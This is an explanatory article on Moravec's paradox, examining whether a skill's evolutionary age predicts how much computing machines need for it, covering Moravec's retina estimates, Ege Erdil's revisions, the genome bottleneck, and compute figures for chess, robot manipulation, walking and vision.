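# Moravec's paradox: does a skill's evolutionary age predict its computational difficulty?

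## What Moravec claimed and how he measured it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that it is fairly easy to program computers to do things people find hard, such as playing chess, and very hard to program them to do things a small child does without effort, such as recognising a cup and picking it up. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988, pp. 15–16) that it was "comparatively easy" to get adult performance from computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He attributed this difference to evolution, because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old.

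The observation came from about twenty years of laboratory work. By 1965 there were programs that proved theorems in logic and geometry, solved calculus problems and played good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford University attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that programs could collect information directly from the physical world. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalled the result as a shock. The reasoning programs were roughly a match for first-year university students in both quality and speed. A robot arm running the best software of the day could need hours to locate and lift a handful of blocks, and it often failed.

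The blocks were a simplified case. A good camera picture reaches the computer as a million numbers, one for the shade of each point, and picking out a teacup or a screwdriver among them was so hard that the first programs did not attempt it. Researchers used bright cubes on a dark tabletop instead. Even then, Moravec wrote in *Robots That Rove* (1984), computers more powerful than the ones that had handled chess and calculus managed to grab a block only "sometimes, with luck". Moravec's test vehicle at Stanford, the Cart, was a camera on wheels controlled remotely by a mainframe. It moved a metre at a time, the computer processed the pictures for about fifteen minutes before each move, and crossing a large room took some five hours. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a person had to type in the moves. A robot that could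 find and move the pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

### Four claims under one name

People now use the name "Moravec's paradox" for at least four different claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that what feels hard to a person is a poor guide to what is hard for a machine. Others made the same point. Marvin Minsky, who had built a block-stacking robot at MIT with Seymour Papert, wrote in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), that many everyday problems had proved more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard, and that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Rodney Brooks, another MIT roboticist, complained in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that early AI researchers had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, and had left out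 tasks such as telling a coffee cup from a chair.

Moravec also made the stronger claim that seeing and moving need far more computing than reasoning does, however hard each feels. This can in principle be tested by measuring each skill's computational difficulty, meaning how much computing a machine needs to match people at it.

Moravec's evolutionary explanation is that sensorimotor skills, those of sensing the world and moving in it, need so much computing because of their evolutionary age, the time since a skill first appeared in an animal's ancestors. In 1984 he called the younger skill of deep thinking "little more than a parlor trick".

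The last claim is a forecast. If a skill's evolutionary age explains its difficulty, machines should take over skills in order from youngest to oldest. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec pictured this as a landscape slowly flooded by rising computing performance. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

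Moravec could be right that perception is hard to compute but wrong about why, since the difficulty might have nothing to do with perception's age. His own early writing supports this possibility. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) lists seeing, hearing, language and common-sense reasoning as the things computers did worst. Language is far younger than sight, so age does not neatly explain the list. At the time, Moravec attributed the difficulty to the large amount of nervous tissue that people devote to these skills.

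### The retina estimate

To quantify his claim about computing, Moravec used the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, to estimate how many computer operations would match the work of a given amount of nerve tissue. Anatomists understood the retina's wiring better than that of any other major circuit in the human nervous system, and robot vision programs do a similar job. Light-sensitive cells pass their signals through intermediate layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre carries a signal for one patch of the image, indicating a difference in light across space (an edge) or over time (a movement).

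Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, set out the calculation as follows. One image calls for a million detections. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for a single detection of comparable quality, so an image costs 100 million instructions. The retina gets through about ten images a second:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second

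That is 10^9 operations a second, or 1,000 MIPS (one MIPS is a million instructions a second). In 1991 Moravec equated this with the speed of a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time. Computers in AI laboratories stayed at roughly 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. At that speed a machine would need about 17 minutes to do what a retina does in one second, which largely explains why the Cart was so slow.

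The least certain number in the product is the 100 instructions, because it depends on how well the program is written. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, put it at "a few hundred", which would raise the total to several billion. Some support comes from what robots could do at a given computing speed. In the 1998 journal article, Moravec reported that 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line in live video and 100 MIPS to follow a road, and judged that 1,000 MIPS would give a coarse sense of three-dimensional space.

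Moravec made an arithmetic error in an older version of the calculation, which he published in 1978 and repeated in 1984. An efficient program took two minutes to do the retina's work on one image, so it could process 30 images an hour. He reasoned that the visual cortex, a thousand times deeper than the retinal layer and handling ten images a second, would do the equivalent of 10,000 retinal operations a second. He converted this to 3 million an hour and concluded that computers were 100,000 times too slow for vision, but 10,000 a second is 36 million an hour. On his premises, computers were more than a million times too slow to match human vision and more than ten million times too slow to match the whole brain, which he took to be ten times larger than the visual system.

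### From the retina to the brain

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) gave a history of his estimates for the whole brain. The first, written up in 1974, compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and came to about 10^12 operations a second. Colleagues found this horribly pessimistic. John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, argued that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

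For *Mind Children*, Moravec again started from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13 for the whole brain. A decade later, for *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina and a cell count ignores that difference. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied his retina figure of 10^9 by 100,000 to get 10^14. This method assumes that a neuron's computing power is proportional to its size.

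Both ratios are rough. The 1998 chapter gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would make the answer 10^12. The 1988 figure therefore needs either a lower count for the retina or an adjustment for something besides cell count. For the volume ratio, Moravec in 2000 described the retinal circuitry as a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which would make the brain about 50,000 times larger. A factor of two matters far less here than the assumption that the rest of the brain computes at the retina's rate, a step Moravec called "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

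For a review commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. He gave relatively little weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody is sure how much computing a full imitation of it would take. Some recent neural network models of retinal cells suggest higher figures than Moravec's. Carlsmith put more trust in estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second plausible (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point). Moravec counted instructions, which are not quite the same unit, but his figures for 1988 and 1998 fall at the low end of that range.

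### The million-fold comparison

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec used these estimates to compare people with the average computer of 1991. The computer was a million times more powerful than people in arithmetic, about equal to them in very narrow areas of rational thought such as playing chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable in perception, control of movement in the real world, and common-sense knowledge.

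Moravec's claim about arithmetic is easy to believe. In 1989 a computer being tested calculated pi to more than a billion decimal places, whereas the longest calculation by hand, which William Shanks published in 1873 after several years of work, ran to 707 digits and was wrong after the 527th. Moravec explained the gap by arguing that the brain is badly organised for arithmetic. In 1984 he had estimated that one hundred-millionth of its neurons, rewired as an adding circuit, could add a thousand numbers a second, and that a whole brain rewired in this way would be 100,000 times as fast as the computers of the day. On this account, the machine is the same in all three comparisons, but the human brain does some of the tasks more efficiently than others.

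The figure for perception, a millionth of human ability, was reached differently. It seems to come from comparing the estimate for the whole brain with a desk computer. No one had measured how well a computer could see compared with a person. The figure is also rough, since 10^13 divided by the million operations a second that Moravec attributed to desk machines gives ten million. For the retina alone, the part he had worked out, the computer fell short by a factor of a thousand.

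### Running, training and the price of reasoning

All of these figures are for running compute, the operations per second that a machine needs to perform a skill it already has. They do not cover training compute, the total number of operations that go into learning the skill, which can be far larger. In Carlsmith's example, ResNet-152, a neural network that labels photographs, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much. In 1998 Moravec expected training to happen on separate machines. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in a robot, would work through the training examples and pass the results on to many cheaper machines. He did not estimate how much compute the training would take. Two skills that look equally difficult on his scale might therefore need very different amounts of training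 compute.

The estimate also covers only the retina's work of detecting edges and motion, not recognising a cup or closing a hand around it. For movement, Moravec relied on the poor performance of laboratory robots and the assumption that motor tissue computes at the same rate as retinal tissue.

Programs running on the computers of the day played games, proved theorems and solved calculus problems nearly as well as people did, and Moravec inferred from them that reasoning takes little computation. He could not have inferred this from the retina method, which scales by volume and so assigns the same amount of computation to every cubic centimetre of brain, whether people use it to reason or to see. To get a low estimate for reasoning, one has to add that the brain reasons inefficiently. Moravec based that claim on the programs themselves and on the evolutionary explanation.

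The programs are weak evidence for a claim about reasoning in general. Moravec conceded in 1991 that they had no common sense. A program for medical diagnosis might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He thought the details of everyday life would overwhelm such programs on existing computers, since each new fact can interact with all the others, and he counted common sense, like perception, among the skills that need a lot of computation. The reasoning that needed little was limited to small, tidy problems that a person had already put into symbols. Even chess needed a lot at the highest level. By Moravec's estimate, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 ran at 3,000 times his figure for the retina.

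Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, had objected to a similar idea before *Mind Children* appeared. Newell (1983) called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is relatively easy to automate and recognition very difficult. He traced the myth to the years 1955 to 1965, when researchers who wrote symbolic programs took up puzzles and proofs, while those who worked with continuous quantities took up recognition. In his account, each group chose the task that best suited its tools.

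## The argument from evolution and Ege Erdil's revision

Moravec traced the difficulty of seeing and moving to their great age. His argument rests on three premises:

1. Natural selection has worked for longer on old skills than on new ones.
2. Longer selection produces better machinery for a skill.
3. Better machinery is harder for engineers to match.

If all three hold, a skill's evolutionary age should predict its computational difficulty. The main modern attempt to repair the argument comes from Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI.

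### Old skills and selected skills

The dates are fairly well established. In *A critique of pure learning*, Anthony Zador (2019) dates the first vertebrates to about 500 million years ago, the basic organisation of the neocortex (the outer layer of a mammal's brain) to about 100 million years ago, and modern humans to only a few hundred thousand years ago.

A skill can be old, however, without selection having improved it much. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gave basic communication as an example. Animals have signalled to one another for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil attributed this to weak selection pressure, meaning that communicating better did little to raise an animal's number of surviving descendants, because a gifted communicator gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly. He therefore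 amended the argument so that age counts only where selection pressure was also strong.

Erdil's example is weaker than his amendment. He compared bandwidth, the amount of information sent per second, and a cable has more bandwidth than a voice for reasons that have little to do with brains. Some animal signals have also been under strong selection. Courtship rituals, which Zador lists among the complex behaviours that vertebrates inherit, help determine whether an animal breeds at all. Still, selection cannot improve a skill that makes no difference to survival or breeding, so some condition like Erdil's has to be right.

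Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, left out age. They argue that people find a task easy if human survival depended on it, and that people are bad at chess because it did not matter to survival. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write. This account does not require dating a skill, but a skill's importance to survival is probably harder to establish than its age.

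### Room for improvement

Erdil also amends the argument to require that evolution did not reach a good design early. If it had, hundreds of millions of further years would not have improved it.

A long experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* offers some evidence on how long improvement can continue. As *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* recounts, Wiser and colleagues measured the fitness of laboratory populations over 50,000 generations and fitted two curves to the results. Both curves slow down with time, but one approaches a ceiling and the other, a power law, has none. The power law fitted much better. On a power law, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by the same factor, and going from 100,000 years to 500 million takes fewer than four such increases. Bacteria are a distant model for brains, but if brains improved in the same way,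 old skills would still be ahead of new ones, though by far less than their ages suggest.

Fitness also differs from performance. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the evolved bacteria in the same experiment yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows in a separate flask, even though they became better at competing. A robot picking up a cup has to meet an absolute standard, and long selection does not guarantee that animals got steadily better by that standard.

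Erdil inferred that evolution had room to improve perception and movement from the fact that AI systems are still poor at some tasks. He admitted that this evidence is not decisive. The inference is also circular if it is used to explain why AI systems are poor at those tasks.

### Matching what evolution built

The premise that better machinery is harder to match depends on what counts as a match. Zador notes that an aeroplane flies faster, higher and farther than a bird and carries more, but cannot dive into water for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He thinks AI researchers are trying to match abilities of this second kind, because by general intelligence they mean a set of specifically human abilities. He thinks only a machine built on principles similar to the brain's will achieve that.

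Some of the machinery is outside the brain. The retina, which Moravec used to estimate the brain's computing power, also adjusts contrast and predicts what is coming next, and according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) it compresses its output by orders of magnitude before sending it to the brain. Erdil likewise counted the eyes and ears as supporting hardware for the brain's best algorithms. A faster computer may not make up for a robot's clumsy gripper and lack of touch sensors.

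Another difficulty for Moravec is that good machinery should need few operations, so a robot that used the same method as an animal might need very little compute to run. The hard part would be discovering the method. Erdil's analysis supports this. He attributed differences in performance to compute, data and algorithms, and judged that leading AI systems in 2024 already equalled or exceeded the brain in compute and used much more data. The brain's remaining advantage therefore had to lie in its algorithms, at least for some tasks. On other tasks AI has the advantage, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them. A machine with a worse algorithm can sometimes compensate with more compute or data, but we can't infer how much more it needs from the skill's age.

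### The genome bottleneck

What evolution could have passed on is limited by the size of the genome. Erdil took the brain to have about 100 trillion connections and allowed one byte for the strength of each:

100 trillion connections × 1 byte = 100 terabytes (TB)

He put the human genome at 400 megabytes (MB). That figure is too low for the 3 billion base pairs he cited, because each pair is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits:

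3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 MB

The correction doesn't change the conclusion, because the genome is still more than 100,000 times too small to store the strength of each connection in the brain, a limit called the genome bottleneck.

Zador reached the same result by counting the bits needed to record which neurons connect, rather than how strongly. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 TB. The limit applies only to large brains. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could specify every connection.

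Erdil concluded that evolution is a poor analogue of training a neural network, because evolution shaped the brain's architecture, its learning procedure and some basic instincts, while each person learns the connection strengths over a lifetime. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, similarly argues that the animals of one generation collectively perform many billions of steps of learning, but what they learn is lost when they die, and the only lasting change is a slight shift in which traits are common.

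If a lifetime's learning is the right analogue of training, one can estimate its size. Erdil assumed that each connection fires between 1 and 100 times a second and that each firing is worth roughly one operation. This gives 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP a second, within the range that Carlsmith found plausible. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so:

10^14 to 10^16 FLOP a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP

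This total covers the whole brain and everything it learns, so it does not show whether seeing takes more learning than reasoning, as Moravec's claim would require. It also leaves out the computation needed to find the brain's design. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) argues that evolution used far more computation than any individual's development does. Erdil later allowed for this in *disagreements on agi timelines*, a podcast conversation with his colleague Matthew Barnett. He put the brain's training at about 10^24 FLOP but thought that even 10^30 might not be enough for machines to match some human abilities, because evolution had billions of years to optimise things in the real world.

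### Inheritance and the need for data

Erdil stressed learning, but Zador drew nearly the opposite lesson from the bottleneck. He argued that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome encodes it as compact rules for wiring the brain. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt straight away. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their own species.

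In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), including Zador, used artificial networks to test whether a small set of rules can carry a working skill. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits, along with a second network, 322 times smaller, that learned to generate those connections. A network built from the smaller one's output scored 94% before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. With 1,038-fold compression, the score was still 79%.

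The bottleneck prevents the genome from listing the brain's connections, but the genome could still supply a good deal of skill at birth. Its size alone therefore doesn't show that skills are learned within a lifetime, as Erdil inferred. The experiment is limited, though, because the brain would need compression of more than 100,000-fold, and recognising digits is much simpler than walking. On a harder test with colour photographs, the compressed networks started ahead of networks trained from scratch but then learned no faster.

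On either reading, evolution passed on a body, some initial wiring and a way of learning. The natural prediction is that people and animals should need little experience to acquire old skills. For contrast, Zador describes a system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. To get that many answers in a year, a child would have to ask a question about every three seconds, day and night. But the amount of experience needed to learn a skill is different from the amount of computation needed. The number of examples required matters a great deal to an engineer who has to collect each one with a real robot, but may not matter to one who already has plenty of recorded examples.

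Even for predictions about data, a skill's evolutionary age is only a rough guide. Moving on legs is equally old in the ancestry of horses and people, but human babies take about a year to walk, much longer than foals do.

### The gap between ordinary and excellent performers

Nobody can observe past selection on most human skills, so Erdil proposed using the gap between the median person and the best, at equal training time, as a proxy. He reasoned that strong selection leaves people roughly equal at a skill, which they then mistake for the skill being easy. A wide gap would suggest that evolution had done little to optimise the skill, and so that AI will automate it earlier. He offered this as one signal among many, and told Barnett that it was his own addition to Moravec's argument and had counterexamples.

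His main example was chess. He estimated that computers needed about 100,000 times more computing, counting improvements in software, to go from middling club player to world champion. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so the gap between players suggests that natural selection never tuned the brain for chess. Barnett's contrasting examples were using a fork, writing with a pencil and assembling IKEA furniture, which most people do about equally well.

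The comparison between running and chess lacks a common unit. When Stuart Buck objected, under a copy of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that gymnasts and basketball players vary hugely, another commenter replied that the claim was about skills people have used for a very long time, such as walking and running. The best marathon time is about two hours, and an ordinary person could walk the distance in about nine, a ratio of only 4.5. But this is a ratio of times, and the chess figure is a ratio of computing. No one in the exchange worked out how much more computing a robot would need to cover the distance at record pace than at walking pace. If it needed a thousand times as much, running ability would not look so uniform.

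Evidence from genetics is mixed on whether strong selection leaves little variation. Zijmers, Abson and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of additive genetic variation vary substantially between species*, compiled 3,209 estimates of heritability from 220 species of animals and plants. Heritability, the share of the differences between individuals that is due to inherited genes, was lowest for traits closely tied to fitness, as Erdil would expect. However, *Leveraging low-cost short-read sequencing*, a review of genetic methods, notes that heritability in such traits is often low because non-genetic variation is high, not because genetic variation is scarce. When Zijmers and colleagues instead measured genetic variation relative to a trait's average, behavioural traits had substantially more than other traits. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives Erdil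 some support, reporting that breeders can generally lower a fitness-related trait faster than they can raise it. This suggests that past selection had already used up many of the easy gains.

Violin playing is a harder case for the proxy. It demands very fine control of the hands, so Moravec's argument would make it difficult for a robot, yet players differ enormously in skill. Practice explains only some of the difference. A well-known 1993 study found that student violinists' skill levels matched the hours they had practised, but Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with a double-blind procedure and did not replicate its core finding. Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues (2014), in *Facing facts about deliberate practice*, found that practice explained about a third of the reliable variation in performance in both music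 and chess. The two therefore look alike when judged by how much variation practice leaves unexplained, even though a person can play chess without using their hands, by calling out the moves.

Surgery raises the same problem. If surgeons with equal training differ widely in how well they operate, the proxy implies early automation, whereas Erdil expected the dexterity involved to delay it. A possible defence is that surgery and the violin are recent activities built on old abilities, and that the wide gap lies in the recent part. This is plausible, but it limits what we can learn from the proxy. Even a mediocre violinist has a human hand and the nervous system to control it, so differences between violinists measure only what some people add to those shared abilities. A robot's builders have to supply the hand and its control system as well.

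The proxy can also fail in the other direction, with skills that everyone practises daily. Nearly all adults add single digits without error, so there is almost no gap, but selection did not perfect this skill and a very simple machine can do it. People may be equally good at using a fork partly because they have all had decades of practice and partly because, once the food reaches the mouth, there is little left to improve. Buck made the related point that walking seems easy to adults because they do not remember learning it. Someone replied that nearly everyone learns to walk with the practice of a normal upbringing, while chess players with similar practice would probably still differ in skill. That is the right comparison, but hardly anyone has spent as many hours on chess as on walking.

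### What counts as one skill

A skill's evolutionary age depends on how the skill is described. Reading is about 5,000 years old if it is described as using writing, but hundreds of millions of years old if it is described as using the eyes. Erdil's essay treats basic communication as old but weakly selected, and language as new. Under either description, conversation should be fairly easy for machines. But following speech is also a form of hearing, which is old and strongly selected, and under that description it should be hard.

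The best reply is to date the inherited wiring a skill uses rather than the skill itself. Zador's account suggests how this might work. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, which points to inherited circuitry, but each person has to learn whose face is whose. Reading is too recent to have much wiring of its own, so it must borrow from vision and language. A machine may need only some of the borrowed parts. A program that receives text as character codes can skip the visual part, though a robot reading a street sign still needs it.

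This makes the argument more precise but much harder to use, because for most human skills nobody knows which wiring is specific to them. It also casts doubt on the claim that reasoning evolved recently. Zador saw no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental neurobiological principle that a mouse's brain lacks. He thought language and reason might be relatively easy to achieve, "provided that the neural foundation is solid".

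Moravec wrote that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) used this dependence as an objection. He called the evolutionary story "highly dubious" and suggested that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a system can learn without the older abilities. As evidence, he cited the early reasoning programs' lack of common sense, which Moravec had conceded in 1991. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) draws a similar lesson from the symbolic AI of the 1960s to 1980s. Narayanan also offered a non-biological explanation. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which moves won, but there is no comparable way to check millions of legal arguments.

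In reply to the claim that intelligence depends on physical intuition, *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system could be intelligent without such intuition and could in theory acquire it without a body, although a body would make this much easier. Experience with language models supports the view that intelligence and physical intuition are at least partly separable. In their 2025 conversation, Erdil and Barnett observed that in about five years models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in the world at competitive programming. Over the same period, the models had improved much less at carrying out plans. Claude, for example, knew the walkthroughs for a Pokémon game but still took around 72 hours to get out of a cave.

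These models had no bodies, so a machine can reason well about programs without first mastering walking or grasping. But they learned from text written by people who could already see, move and handle things. Some of what these older abilities contribute to reasoning may have reached the models through that text. If so, the models' success does not show that reasoning takes little computation to develop from scratch.

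## How much computing and data old and new skills have needed

If age makes a skill hard to compute, then seeing, walking and handling objects should take more computing than chess, mathematics or writing. Nobody has checked this on a representative sample of skills. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan points out that AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving these out makes difficulty for people and difficulty for machines look inversely related. The evidence comes from a few systems with reported or estimated compute, and it looks different for the compute used to run them, the compute used to train them, and the data.

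### Chess and the retina

Moravec's own figure for Deep Blue counts against the paradox. The IBM machine, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed chess moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer. That is 3,000 times the 1,000 MIPS that Moravec estimated for the retina, and 300 times the 10,000 MIPS he thought enough to find three-dimensional objects in clutter.

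Moravec took the figure of three million MIPS as support for his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. The first is a thirtieth of the second, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But no one had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Comparing Deep Blue with the retina isn't a fair test of Moravec's claim about computing either. Deep Blue won by brute-force search through enormous numbers of positions, so its speed reflects how much computing one method used, not the minimum that good chess requires. The retina does only the first stage of vision. In 1978 Moravec took the visual system to be a tenth of the brain, which on his 1998 figures comes to 10 million MIPS, about three times Deep Blue's speed. Given how rough these estimates are, they put world-class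 chess and human vision at about the same amount of computing.

The result also depends on which chess player the machine has to match. Erdil's factor of 100,000 between a middling club player and the world champion is large enough to outweigh the difference between two skills.

### What developers have spent on robot hands

The best data on training compute for manipulation come from Epoch AI, which estimated the compute used to train 26 models that had controlled real robots handling real objects. It fitted one trend to the largest of these and another to the largest AI models of any kind. In August 2025, the manipulation trend was at about 1% of the overall trend. The gap between individual models can be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, took 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took 5.0 × 10^26, about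 8,000 times as much.

Even these totals overstate the computing used to teach robots to move. Many robot models start from a network already trained on text and images, and Epoch AI counted that earlier training too. Among the ten models it examined more closely, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 used the most computing for robot-specific training, about 10^23 FLOP. But the totals leave out the computing used for simulations and artificial training data, which can be large. NVIDIA used its Cosmos models, which generate video, to produce data for the earlier GR00T-N1. The biggest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 20 times the total for GR00T-N1.

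Developers have used far more training compute on the younger skills than on the older ones, the reverse of Moravec's order. But robots still can't handle objects as well as people do, so the figures don't show how much compute that skill needs. Human-level manipulation might need more than any language model has used. The data suggest that a shortage of compute isn't what holds robots back at present, because several of the strongest manipulation models come from companies that also train much larger models. Epoch AI infers that these companies have more compute available for manipulation but can't yet use it effectively.

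The amount of computing that reasoning needs isn't fixed either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, records how well the company's models predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and reward. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more.

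Some of the models under the limit were among the most capable of their time, and they used less than a fifth as much computing as Grok 4. A skill's computational difficulty therefore depends on the date and the method as well as the skill. Still, 10^26 is ten times the top of Erdil's range for everything a person learns by age 30, and π0.5 is below the bottom of that range.

### Walking

Walking is a better test than manipulation because robots can now do it fairly well. Animals have walked on land for more than 350 million years, whereas the human hand and its skill with tools are only a few million years old. If older skills are harder to compute, walking should be harder than manipulation.

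Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained controllers for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Training took 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot practised at the same time. Every ten seconds, each copy received a new command for speed and direction, and a fifth of the time the command was to stand still. The program rewarded a copy for following the command, lifting its feet and staying upright, and ended the attempt if any part other than a foot touched the ground. The researchers then ran the trained controllers on the real robots.

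The card can perform a little under 10^14 FLOP a second, which sets a rough upper limit on the training compute:

15 minutes × 60 seconds × 10^14 FLOP a second ≈ 10^17 FLOP

This includes the simulation itself. π0.5 took about 600,000 times as much computing. Other walking controllers have needed more, but still far less than π0.5. *RuN* (2025) describes one that reaches 2.5 metres a second, a running pace, after about eight hours of training on the same kind of card, or at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP.

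The running compute is tiny as well. The network in *RuN* has two layers of 256 units and updates its commands 50 times a second. A network of that type and size has roughly a million connections, each needing a multiplication and an addition:

1,000,000 connections × 2 operations × 50 updates a second = 100,000,000 FLOP a second

That is a tenth of Moravec's figure for the retina and about equal to his figure for a housefly. The complete controller needs somewhat more computing, because this network only corrects a basic motion that another component supplies. *Booster Gym* (2025) reports that a similar controller takes less than a thousandth of a second to choose each movement. Llama 3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, needs about two operations per number, or 810 billion in total, to produce one fragment of a word. The same number of operations would run the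 walking network for more than two hours.

These controllers don't do everything a toddler does. A person or another program tells the robot how fast to go and in which direction, and choosing a path across a cluttered room would require additional computation for vision. One could also count upright walking as a recent skill, since human ancestors have done it for only a few million years. Walking and tool use would then be about equally old, and age would predict similar difficulty rather than a gap this large.

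### Why simulation suits walking

Training a robot to walk takes few resources, largely because the robot can practice in a computer simulation. It typically needs tens of millions of interactions with its surroundings to develop a stable gait. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), this would take months of continuous operation on a physical robot, with constant wear, frequent falls and someone standing by to reset it.

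A simulator never matches reality exactly, so developers vary its physics during training. Seo and colleagues randomised friction, the robot's mass and the delay before its motors respond, and shoved the simulated robots every few seconds. A controller that copes with the whole range will probably cope with the real robot, whose properties should fall within that range. *Booster Gym* compared how the joints moved during ten seconds of walking in simulation and in reality, and found that its range covered the real behaviour.

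This works because a walking robot is a set of stiff parts that touches its surroundings mostly with the soles of its feet. A few numbers describe most of what can vary, and a fall is easy to detect. A wet sponge is much harder to simulate. It changes shape wherever the gripper presses, it touches the pan over a whole surface, and the friction depends on how much water and grease lie between them. *NeuroAI and Beyond* notes that a human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, which report pressure, texture and slipping. A simulator would have to reproduce such signals for a robot to learn from them. The program also needs a test for whether the pan is clean, and a different one for whether a shirt is folded.

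Simulation has also worked for training robot hands to handle a single stiff object. In 2019 OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting the simulation, which is thousands of times more than walking took in 2025. Part of that difference must be due to improvements in methods over those six years.

### Seeing

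People used to cite computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox, but Narayanan now uses it as a counterexample. Around 2012 and 2013, programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects in photographs, because researchers had begun training large neural networks on graphics chips with big collections of labelled images. Most of the ideas behind these programs dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. Narayanan concludes that a similar breakthrough could come in robotics, despite what the paradox seems to imply.

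Moravec did not treat the paradox as a permanent barrier, so this is a good reply only to people who do. He argued in a 1998 article that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster computers, and a breakthrough in vision that had to wait for cheap chips fits that account well. One of his examples was reading printed text. Good programs appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on rules that programmers had written for the parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. He expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

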